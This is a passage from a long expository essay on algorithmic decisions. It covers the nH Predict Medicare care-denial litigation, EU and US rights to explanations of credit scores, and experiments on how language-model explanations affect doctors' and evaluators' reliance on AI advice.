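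In its *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026), UnitedHealth Group denies that nH Predict replaced doctors. It says that after eight to twelve weeks of training, medical directors review each patient individually against Medicare's criteria and never rely on the tool to refuse care.

Both accounts could be partly true. A coordinator who can't refuse care still chooses when to send a case to a doctor who can, and a target for total days gives her a reason to send it early. The doctor might then judge the case honestly, but the prediction would have influenced when that review took place.

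One record is harder to reconcile with the company's account. Frances Walter, who was 85 and allergic to pain medicine, had a shattered shoulder and a predicted stay of 16.6 days. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day. Two days before the refusal, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate while asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The doctor treated the estimate as relevant to whether she qualified, though citing it isn't the same as depending on it. This happened in 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, and her insurer was a different company.

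### What an average leaves out

A prediction can be exactly right on average and still be a bad rule for ending care. Suppose that of ten similar patients, six need 10 days in a nursing home, three need 16 and one needs 42. They need 150 days in total, so predicting 15 days for each is exactly right on average. If the insurer stops paying for everyone on day 15, three patients lose a day of care and one loses 27. The six who need 10 days still go home on day 10, so the insurer pays for 120 days instead of 150.

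The predicted average was right because long stays balanced short ones, but the cut-off shortens only the long ones. To come within 1% of the projected total, the insurer would have to cover the 42-day patient's full stay. A target for the total is therefore compatible with individual care, as long as nobody enforces it patient by patient.

An insurer can reasonably use such an average to budget for thousands of patients, and a coordinator can use it to order a walker or arrange home care before a patient leaves. But by day 15, the staff have watched this patient for two weeks and know whether she can stand, dress and take her own medicine, so a forecast based on patients who resembled her at the start of her stay adds little.

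The database also records how long people stayed, which may differ from how long they needed to stay. Some people will have left because their insurer stopped paying, so past decisions shaped the data, as they did with the asthma patients. If naviHealth adds stays that ended on the predicted date to its database, later predictions will seem to confirm the earlier ones.

### What reversals on appeal can and can't show

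The people suing UnitedHealth allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals against its refusals. They present this as the algorithm's error rate. Their complaint, as quoted in Arnall Golden Gregory's *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, says that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate" and that only about 0.2% of policyholders will appeal.

The second figure undermines the first. If a is the share of refusals that patients appeal, the share of all refusals that are wrong is

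P(wrong) = a × P(wrong | appealed) + (1 − a) × P(wrong | not appealed).

If patients appeal 0.2% of 100,000 refusals and win 90% of those appeals, reviewers reverse 180 refusals and uphold 20. Nobody reviews the other 99,800, so even if reviewers decide every appeal correctly, the error rate across all 100,000 refusals could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%.

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the true rate lower than 90%. But the sickest patients may be the least able to appeal. An executive at a hospice and palliative care hospital in the Bronx told STAT that patients with three months to live faced an appeals process lasting up to two and a half years.

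An appeal also reviews the refusal rather than the prediction. Reviewers may see records the insurer lacked, and they can disagree with one another, as Livanta and the judge did over Millam. High reversal rates aren't unique to nH Predict either. The American Council on Science and Health's *The AIgorithm That Said No* reports that 80% of appeals over prior authorization (approval before treatment starts) succeeded at least partly in 2024. The complaint's figure for UnitedHealth's own prior authorization refusals is over 80%, and the company says its coordinators stopped using nH Predict for those reviews in May 2023.

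A 2024 Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019, when naviHealth began managing that care, to 22.7% in 2022. Unlike the reversal rate, the refusal rate doesn't depend on who appeals. But it covers all such care, including in rehabilitation hospitals, where the company says it doesn't use nH Predict. The increase could also, in principle, mean that the insurer was catching more unnecessary stays.

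Independent clinicians could estimate the share of wrong refusals to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400 without seeing the predictions. They should also review a sample of approvals, since paying for unnecessary weeks is a mistake too. If the alleged 90% is accurate, UnitedHealth has had good reason to commission such a review for years.

### The Lokken lawsuit

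The estate of Gene Lokken, whose coverage ended after about 19 days, is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action filed in November 2023. Most of the other plaintiffs lost coverage after 8 to 19 days, according to *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and disciplined or fired employees who departed from its predictions.

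The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) let two of the plaintiffs' seven claims proceed. Judge John Tunheim dismissed the claims for unjust enrichment and insurance bad faith, and three under state statutes, because federal Medicare law overrides state law on the same subjects. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth's own policy documents say that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians" make the decisions. The court can compare what the company did with what it promised, but it won't decide whether each patient needed more care or whether using an algorithm was reasonable.

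None of the plaintiffs had completed Medicare's four levels of appeal, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Judge Tunheim excused them from this requirement. At that stage of the case, he had to accept their allegations as true. They alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that neared the last level, so that no case ever reached a court.

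In her March 9 *Order* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins told UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what savings the company expected when it bought naviHealth, and whether the designers meant the tool to replace doctors' decisions. She also ordered it to produce evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors going back to November 2017. Those records could confirm or refute what former employees told STAT. She let the company withhold the source code and underlying data as irrelevant to the contract claims. Under this ruling, the plaintiffs can try to prove that the algorithm displaced doctors without seeing the details of its calculations.

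Little of this evidence is public yet, and the most informative so far is UnitedHealth's own description of the process. According to Tunheim's 2025 ruling, the company denied any use of nH Predict, but in its February 2026 filing it said that coordinators use the tool to plan care and schedule reviews.

By August 10, 2026, neither side had questioned any witnesses under oath. On September 1, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a defense that courts can't second-guess prices a regulator has approved. The defense is aimed at the argument in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for a review by clinicians that they didn't get. In May, the *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31 to ask the court to certify the class and set December 2027 as the target for the case to be ready for trial.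 But in September the court extended one deadline and asked for proposals to move others. Three plaintiffs who were listed as individuals in the 2025 ruling have since been replaced by their estates.

### Rules that require an individual decision

Medicare has always limited coverage to care that is "reasonable and necessary." *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) explains that neither Congress nor the health department has given the phrase a binding definition, and that this vagueness is useful because it lets decision-makers consider each patient's circumstances. Covering the same number of days for everyone with a similar profile would defeat that purpose.

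Federal rules, which regulators tightened in 2023, require a Medicare Advantage insurer to consider the patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the program, addressed cases like Millam's in guidance issued in February 2024. The guidance allows an insurer to use an algorithm to predict a length of stay, but not to end coverage based on that prediction alone.

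Ziegler thinks the 2023 changes put too much weight on procedure before the decision and too little on enforcement afterwards. She wants insurers to disclose more data about refusals and write more specific refusal letters, and patients to get more help with appeals. Her criticism fits the naviHealth dispute well, because a doctor's signature on each refusal can satisfy the procedure without showing how managers treat doctors and coordinators who keep approving care.

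California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from using an algorithm that bases its decision solely on group data, and it allows only a licensed physician or another qualified professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Texas went further in 2025 and prohibited automated systems from making such refusals even in part. These laws probably do little for patients like Lokken, because federal law displaces state rules on Medicare Advantage coverage. Tunheim dismissed the California claim in the Lokken case for that reason. The state laws mainly protect people in private plans that states regulate.

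The direction of federal policy is less clear. In April 2025 CMS declined to adopt a proposed rule that would have required Medicare Advantage insurers to make sure their AI tools treated patients equitably. It also announced a trial for traditional Medicare, starting in six states in January 2026, in which companies use AI to help screen requests for certain treatments. Clinicians have to make any refusals, but the companies earn a share of the savings, so they have much the same interest in refusing care as naviHealth had.

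### When overriding costs the employee

All these rules rely on a professional who is free to disagree with the algorithm. That freedom is worth little if she pays for using it. Let q again be the chance that the advice is wrong, L_o the loss from overriding good advice and L_m the loss from following bad advice. Now add a penalty, c, that she suffers whenever she overrides. If she weighs her own penalty alongside the other losses, she will override only when

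q > (L_o + c) / (L_o + L_m).

Suppose that ending care too soon is four times as bad as paying for an unnecessary extension, so L_o is 1 and L_m is 4. Without a penalty, she should extend the stay if there is more than a 20% chance that the patient still needs care. If the prospect of a bad evaluation adds a penalty of 3 for overriding, she will extend it only if that chance is more than 80%. At a penalty of 4, she will never override, even if she is certain that the algorithm is wrong.

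A better explanation of nH Predict wouldn't change this. It might help her estimate q, but she could already see that Millam wasn't allowed to stand. The penalty matters more here than automation bias, because she may not believe the algorithm. The penalty is also stronger than the blame that bail judges risk when they depart from a recommendation, because her manager can impose it even if her decision turns out well.

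UnitedHealth has a legitimate reason to supervise its coordinators. Some may extend every stay because it is easier than arguing with a family, and an insurer that never checked would pay for many unnecessary weeks. But the company can't distinguish careless extensions from necessary ones by comparing coordinators' decisions with the predicted date. It could instead have a reviewer read a sample of patients' notes, and it could track how patients fared after they went home.

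The case of another plaintiff, Carol Clemens, shows why that count matters. According to Ziegler's summary of the complaint, her doctor had prescribed a nursing-home stay until at least January 18, 2024, but UnitedHealth stopped paying after about ten days, when she couldn't walk unaided or eat solid food. She went home on January 3, fell three days later and spent more than two weeks in hospital with bleeding in her brain. A target for nursing-home days would count her early departure as days saved and exclude the hospital stay.

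## Credit scores and the European right to an explanation

A credit score is an estimate of how likely someone is to pay what they owe. Banks, phone companies and other businesses often buy these scores from specialist agencies, so the business that turns a customer away may not know how the agency calculated the score. European Union law gives the customer a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, clarified this right in 2025. The explanation has to be simple enough for an ordinary person to use, and the agency can't avoid giving one by saying that its formula is secret or complicated. The right to an explanation doesn't entitle the customer to the loan or contract.

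### A refusal over €10 a month

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a contract costing €10 a month to a woman the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from telling her anything more.

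In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled for CK because the agency hadn't told her enough to understand her result. The agency had given her a score and said that it weighted certain "socio-demographic" data about her equally. The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, decided that the agency had done its duty. The agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling, so she went to court again.

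The second court noticed that the score the agency had disclosed to CK showed her as a very good customer, while the assessment behind the refusal apparently rated her as unable to pay €10 a month. Even a clear explanation of the disclosed score would not have accurately explained the refusal.

The court's expert thought CK needed her own data, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answer. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law required all this, and what should happen if the information included trade secrets or other people's data.

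### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU put CK's case on hold while it dealt with a German one, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). A lender had refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a company that scores German consumers. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

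This mattered because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has special rules for decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation under those rules. And the lender couldn't give her one, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

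The EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. So a prediction can legally count as a decision when the people who receive it nearly always act on it.

The ruling sets no numerical threshold for strong reliance. As MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains, the German court still had to establish whether the score had determined the decision to refuse OQ and whether an exception made the scoring lawful. An agency's legal duties therefore depend partly on how its customers use its scores. If a bank's staff really weigh other evidence, the score may fall outside the special rules.

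### What the agency has to explain

People argued for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. The phrase "an explanation of the decision reached" appears only in its preamble, which isn't binding by itself. Article 15 gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved," which could mean no more than a general description of the system. In CK's case, the CJEU held that Article 15 does give people a right to an explanation of both how the system works and the result it reached. It reasoned that people can't use their right to contest an automated decision unless they understand why it was made.

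The agency must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied," so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. In CK's case, that includes explaining why the assessment behind the refusal differed from the score she was shown. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't use either. The complexity of a system doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it, but the explanation can be simple. The CJEU suggested telling the person how much a change in her data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

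CK can't check whether a simple explanation is true, which the expert's longer list would have helped her do. The ruling only partly solves this problem. If an agency says the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Officials with the formula and CK's data could rerun her score and compare the result with what the agency told her.

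Austrian law had generally barred access when it would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide this in advance, because someone has to weigh the interests in each case. The Wisconsin Supreme Court, by contrast, let judges use COMPAS in Loomis's case although nobody in the courtroom had seen its formula.

### Three explanations of one refusal

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with the formula

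S = 640 + I/50 − 40M − (U − 30) + 10A

and lends to anyone with at least 600 points. I is monthly income in euros, M is the number of missed payments on file, and U is the percentage of the applicant's credit card limits in use (anything below 30 counts as 30). A is the number of years at the current address, up to five. An applicant earns €2,000 a month, has two missed payments on file, uses 80% of her limits and moved a year ago. Her score is 640 + 40 − 80 − 50 + 10, or 560, and the bank refuses her. (The formula is invented, and a real one could be much more complicated.)

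The table shows what she could do with each of three explanations.

| What the bank tells her | Correct | Contest | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General description:** the score uses income, missed payments, card balances and time at address | She can ask for all her data, without knowing where to look first | The use of her address | Very little |
| **Main factors:** missed payments cost 80 points and card balances cost 50 | A payment wrongly marked as missed | The weight on missed payments | Lower her balances, without knowing how far |
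| **Counterfactual:** she would have been approved at 40% of her card limits | Her balances, if they are wrong | Very little | Aim for 40% |

Suppose she made one of the two "missed" payments on time. Correcting the record would add 40 points and bring her score to 600, so the lender should have approved the loan. The list of main factors would probably help her find the mistake. The counterfactual about her cards is true, but it could lead her to spend months paying down debt when she only needed to get the record corrected.

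The bank could have chosen a different counterfactual, since she would also have reached 600 with one missed payment instead of two, five years at her address, or an income of €4,000. The one about missed payments would help her find the error, and the one about her address would give her grounds to object that the bank penalizes people who move for work. A bank that wanted to avoid an argument could tell her only about her cards. That alone shouldn't satisfy the CJEU's test, since she still wouldn't know that the bank had used her address. Giving her several counterfactuals along with the main factors would be much better and hardly more work.

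Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes a counterfactual from "actionable recourse," which tells people what they can do. A 55-year-old can't use a counterfactual saying that the bank would have approved someone of 50. His example of useful advice is to cancel some credit cards, but even that can lower a score. If this applicant owes €1,600 against total limits of €2,000 and cancels an unused card with a €400 limit, she'll be using 100% of her limits and her score will fall by 20 points. Advice can also go out of date. If the bank raises its cut-off to 620 while she is paying down her cards, reaching 40% will no longer be enough.

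As with COMPAS, anyone who can run a model can find counterfactuals by changing one input at a time, even if nobody can follow its calculation. So the European right to an explanation doesn't amount to a ban on complex models.

Górski thinks that even an accurate technical explanation leaves out the legal justification for the decision. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires lenders to use relevant and accurate information about a consumer's income, expenses and other "financial and economic circumstances." A counterfactual can show an applicant that she would have got the loan if she hadn't recently moved, but the bank would still have to justify treating a move as a financial circumstance. This seems right, and a bank can give that justification without examining the model's inner workings.

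### Who can ask whom for what

The GDPR's special rules cover only decisions made entirely by machine, so they may not help someone refused by a loan officer who looked at a score along with other evidence. Two newer laws partly fill that gap. The table lists the main EU rights.

| Provision | Who has the right | Who must respond | What they get | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | People subject to a solely automated decision with significant effects | The organization that makes it, including some scoring agencies | Information about the logic and likely consequences, when it obtains their data and again on request | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case |
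| GDPR, Article 22 | The same people | The same organization | A ban on such decisions unless a contract requires them, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents; then human intervention and a chance to contest | A law that authorizes the decisions sets its own safeguards |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People who believe that a decision based on a listed high-risk AI system harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights | The organization using the system | The AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision | Critical infrastructure, exceptions in other laws, and cases where EU law already gives this right |
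| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Consumers whose creditworthiness a lender assesses with automated processing | The lender | The logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision | Consumer credit only |

Górski notes that credit scoring systems count as high-risk under the AI Act. But the Act's right to an explanation, in Article 86, applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one, so he concludes that borrowers must rely on the Consumer Credit Directive. National laws under that directive were due to apply from November 20, 2026. Those laws probably wouldn't help CK, because an ordinary phone contract isn't a loan.

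It is hard to say when Article 86 takes effect. Most of the AI Act began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Days earlier, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those rules now start on December 2, 2027. The amendments don't postpone Article 86 itself, so on a literal reading people have had this right since August.

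A company could argue that the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, and that Article 86 covers nothing until they apply. Another amended rule exempts systems already in use when the postponed rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. Taken literally, this exemption could leave people with no right to an explanation of decisions based on an older private system, even after 2027. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

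The GDPR may change too. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) reported in July that a separate proposal to amend it was still going through the EU's legislative process and that governments disagreed about its content. India's data protection law gives people less than the GDPR does. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it entitles them to a summary of their data and how an organization processes it, but not to any information about a particular decision.

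### American refusal notices

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its main regulation, Regulation B, a lender must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that her score was too low isn't enough. The duty is the same whether a person or a machine made the decision, so an applicant doesn't have to prove that the process was automated, as she may have to in Europe.

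The applicant in the example gets a short list of main factors. Official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender write "length of residence" without saying whether her stay was too short or how long would have been enough. She would learn that missed payments and card balances counted against her, which might be enough for her to find the error in her file, but she would not learn that she needed to reduce her balances to 40% of her limits.

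The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two guidance documents on how these duties apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03 said a lender can't excuse itself by saying its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand," a phrase the law firm Krieg DeVault repeats. Circular 2023-03 dealt with lenders that tick a reason on the agency's sample form when it isn't the real one. The agency has since withdrawn both. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* gives May 12, 2025 as the withdrawal date for the 2022 circular, and the accounting firm Forvis Mazars (2025) lists the 2023 circular among 67 documents withdrawn together.

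The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew guidance, interpretive rules, policy statements and advisory opinions. It didn't repeal the Act or Regulation B. Since neither makes an exception for complex models, a lender that can't identify its real reasons is probably still breaking the law. But the lender no longer has official guidance saying so, and the CFPB may be less inclined to pursue it.

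### Why people might be owed reasons

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives a moral argument for such laws in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She bases it on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy," the ability to present their interests and values to decision-makers and to pursue those interests within an institution. This matters most in institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them. Someone who doesn't know the rules can't plan around them beforehand, and can't spot a mistake or hold anyone to account afterwards. Vredenburgh concludes that people have a right to know how the rules led to the decision and what justifies the rules, provided the burden of explaining is tolerable.

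Her argument explains why a refused applicant is owed something even if the score is very accurate. Accuracy benefits the bank and borrowers as a group, but this applicant still doesn't know what to do next. Her argument also suggests that a counterfactual given after the refusal comes rather late, because the applicant could have paid down her cards before applying if she had known they counted.

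Lenders object that people who know the rules will game them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, define gaming narrowly, as socially undesirable behavior that wins people results they don't deserve. The applicant isn't gaming if she pays down her cards out of her wages, because that makes her a safer borrower. She is gaming if she borrows €800 from her brother, pays down the cards the day before she applies and returns the money a week later. The bank then learns less from card balances and may need further checks. But nobody can fake five years of on-time payments, so the objection is a reason to keep only some details secret. Cofone and Strandburg also cite a 2022 paper by Qiaochu Wang and colleagues, which found that making an algorithm transparent can improve its predictions even though people game it.

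Companies also want to stop competitors from copying a model they paid to develop. Cofone and Strandburg accept that this can be legitimate, but they don't think a company's word should be enough. They see companies that make such decisions as agents of the public to some degree, and point out that secrecy can hide a poor or self-serving design as easily as a valuable one. They propose that regulators first look at the pattern of errors, which a company can publish without revealing its formula. Large differences between social groups, or errors that mostly go in one direction, would create a presumption in favor of further disclosure, which the company could try to rebut.

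Suppose that 900 of 1,000 loan applicants would repay, and that a bank refuses 180 of them but accepts only five of the 100 who wouldn't. The bank has little reason to correct this imbalance, because it loses money when borrowers default, while mistaken refusals mostly hurt the applicants. The bank also never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, just as courts never learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A regulator would have to estimate the number of mistaken refusals, perhaps by having the bank lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse.

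Disclosure can also vary by recipient. An applicant could get the main factors in her score and some counterfactuals, and a regulator could get the formula, while competitors get neither. The CJEU's procedure for trade secrets is similar. Cofone and Strandburg think that when such arrangements are possible, secrecy is justified far less often than people assume. Even where the risk of gaming or copying is real, they say, companies can usually disclose what kind of data they trained the model on and its main design choices.

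The objection from cost is strongest for small decisions. An hour of a trained employee's time could easily cost the phone company more than it would earn from a €10 contract. But once a company has built the software, producing a counterfactual for one more customer costs almost nothing. Cost is therefore a better argument against reviewing every refusal by hand than against explaining it.

### A reason is not a reversal

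An explanation may show an applicant that the bank was right to refuse her. If both missed payments were hers, the explanation is accurate, her score remains 560 and she still doesn't get the loan. If the explanation reveals a mistake in her file, the GDPR gives her a right to have it corrected, and in some cases to compensation, but it doesn't give her a general right to borrow.

The right to human intervention goes further, because it puts her case before someone who could override the score, though that person may still confirm the refusal. The review is most likely to help when she can supply a fact that the model lacked, such as proof that she paid on time. She gains very little if the reviewer has no authority to override the score or sees nothing else. Even a ruling that an automated refusal was unlawful wouldn't get her the loan, since a bank employee could consider the application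 properly and refuse it again.

The CJEU didn't decide CK's dispute either. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a CJEU press release, explains that the court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to apply it. So in February 2025 the case, which began over a phone contract that would have cost CK €120 a year, went back to Vienna for a judge to work out what the agency had to tell her. An Austrian court had ruled more than five years earlier that she was owed an explanation.

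## Experiments in which language models explain their advice

Most of the models in the earlier cases produced a score or a forecast, and people had to work out the reasons themselves, if they could. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write fluent reasons for any recommendation, including a wrong one. Those reasons may not describe how the model reached its recommendation, and even when they do, they may not help people tell good advice from bad. In most experiments so far, written reasons made people follow advice more often without making them better at judging when to follow it.

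### Moles and four kinds of explanation

One of the most detailed medical studies appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Its 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, by Xu, Hu and colleagues, describes two experiments. In the first, 623 people without medical training judged from photographs whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs with an AI's answers, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten of the answers were right and two were wrong.

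The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four displays. The simplest showed only the AI's answer and its confidence. The others added a heat map of the areas of the image that contributed to the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a paragraph of reasons written by a language model. Accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each display.

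| What people saw | All cases | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Of the four displays, written reasons helped most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. The extra harm compared with the bare answer was statistically significant, but the overall differences between the four displays were not.

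Whether written reasons are worth having depends on how often the AI is right. If a is the share of cases it gets right, g the gain in those cases and l the loss in the others, the average effect is

a × g − (1 − a) × l.

Compared with the AI's answer alone, adding written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Reasons therefore improve average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people would respond the same way to a less accurate AI. But this calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, and most of the improvement in the experiment came from harmless moles. Since half of the photographs showed melanomas, the published averages imply that accuracy on melanomas rose by only about one point.

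The written reasons were hard for a layperson to check. In one case the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the reason it gave was that the mole's two halves didn't match. Asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma, so the reason seemed medically sound even though the diagnosis was wrong. When the AI was right, written reasons also helped people more than heat maps or similar images did, and this advantage was larger when dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor.

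A separate image model made the diagnosis, and the language model then wrote reasons to support it without access to how the image model had reached its answer. The experiment therefore shows how people respond to plausible reasons, but not how they would respond to reasons that accurately described how the image model reached its answer.

### Whether physicians resisted the bad advice

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of skin diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. The physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases without its help and 33% with it. Wrong answers from the AI made no significant difference to their accuracy, whichever display they saw.

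*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe's MIT article about the study, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They gained about 26 points from it and 18 from written reasons, but according to the preprint that difference wasn't statistically significant. Written reasons did help the physicians match their confidence more closely to how often they were right.

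In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu attributes the physicians' resilience to an expert's ability to check an explanation against existing knowledge. That is plausible, but the evidence for resilience is weaker than it looks. Physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have few right answers to lose. They also resisted good advice. The three diagnoses they listed included the right one in about 60% of cases, so in at least one case in five the AI gave the right answer and they didn't list it.

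A comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is more informative. A larger share of the students were "deferential," which the researchers define as getting cases right only when the AI was right. This measure can overstate deference, because it also counts students who ignored the AI and made a different mistake.

Doctors and AI systems can also make the same mistakes independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared physicians who saw an AI's suggestions with others for whom the AI ran unseen. When the suggestion was wrong, physicians who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%). Those who hadn't seen it did so in 19 of 47 (40%), and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Counting every shared error as automation bias would have greatly exaggerated the AI's influence.

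Experience protected much less against wrong advice in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, even the most experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. Unlike the physicians judging skin diseases, these radiologists were usually right on their own, so bad advice could lower their accuracy far more.

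### Step-by-step reasons for radiologists

A radiology trial has the best result so far for written explanations. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, April 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 American radiologists assess 20 cases each. Each case had a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasons (a chain of thought).

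| Format of the advice | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little explanation | 75% | 5.0 points, not significant | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 2.5 points, not significant | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons were also significantly more accurate than those who saw the other two formats. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasons helped them notice and correct GPT-4's mistakes. The figures fit that explanation when step-by-step reasons are compared with the list of five. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasons as with hardly any explanation, so the reasons don't seem to have helped them catch more errors than a bare diagnosis did.

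Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it wrote step-by-step reasons and 15 when it gave a short answer. Radiologists followed about nine in ten correct diagnoses, so the extra correct case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 percentage points between the two groups.

The researchers' own checks gave mixed results. The step-by-step format kept its advantage when they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant advantage in cases where GPT-4 performed the same in every format. When they instead adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, its advantage over the short diagnosis narrowly missed statistical significance.

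These results may differ from those of the dermatology study because the radiologists, who had almost 14 years of experience on average, could compare each step with the scan. The people judging moles weren't trained to do that. The form of the explanation also mattered in the trial. The list of five came with written justifications too, yet radiologists who saw it were the most likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options can look complete and discourage people from thinking of others.

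GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so combining the two was less accurate than using the better one alone, as was usually the case in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled. Better explanations, which are supposed to help people override the AI only when it is wrong, may have narrowed that gap in this trial but didn't close it.

### More agreement without better decisions

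To measure what reasons add to an AI's advice, an experiment must compare people who see the advice with reasons to people who see the same advice without them. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison in a real selection process. In the experiment, 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 early-stage proposals. Some worked without AI, some saw only an AI's recommendations, and some saw recommendations with written reasons. Of the evaluators, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners for MIT Solve, which supports projects addressing social problems, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2024).

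Evaluators who saw AI recommendations were 19% more likely than people working alone to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. They also screened better, whether they saw the recommendations alone or with written reasons. Adding written reasons made evaluators follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions. Reasons that were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria had the most influence, which suggests that people took a coherent explanation as a sign of sound judgment.

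Lane and colleagues also found some evidence that written reasons led people to reject more of the unconventional proposals with high potential. This possibility is worrying because a rejected proposal may never be tried, so the evaluators may never learn that they were wrong. For the same reason, the quality of these decisions is harder to measure than the accuracy of a diagnosis.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that used questions with known answers. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, then asked 320 people to predict either whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only the prediction, while three others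 also saw neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive reasons.

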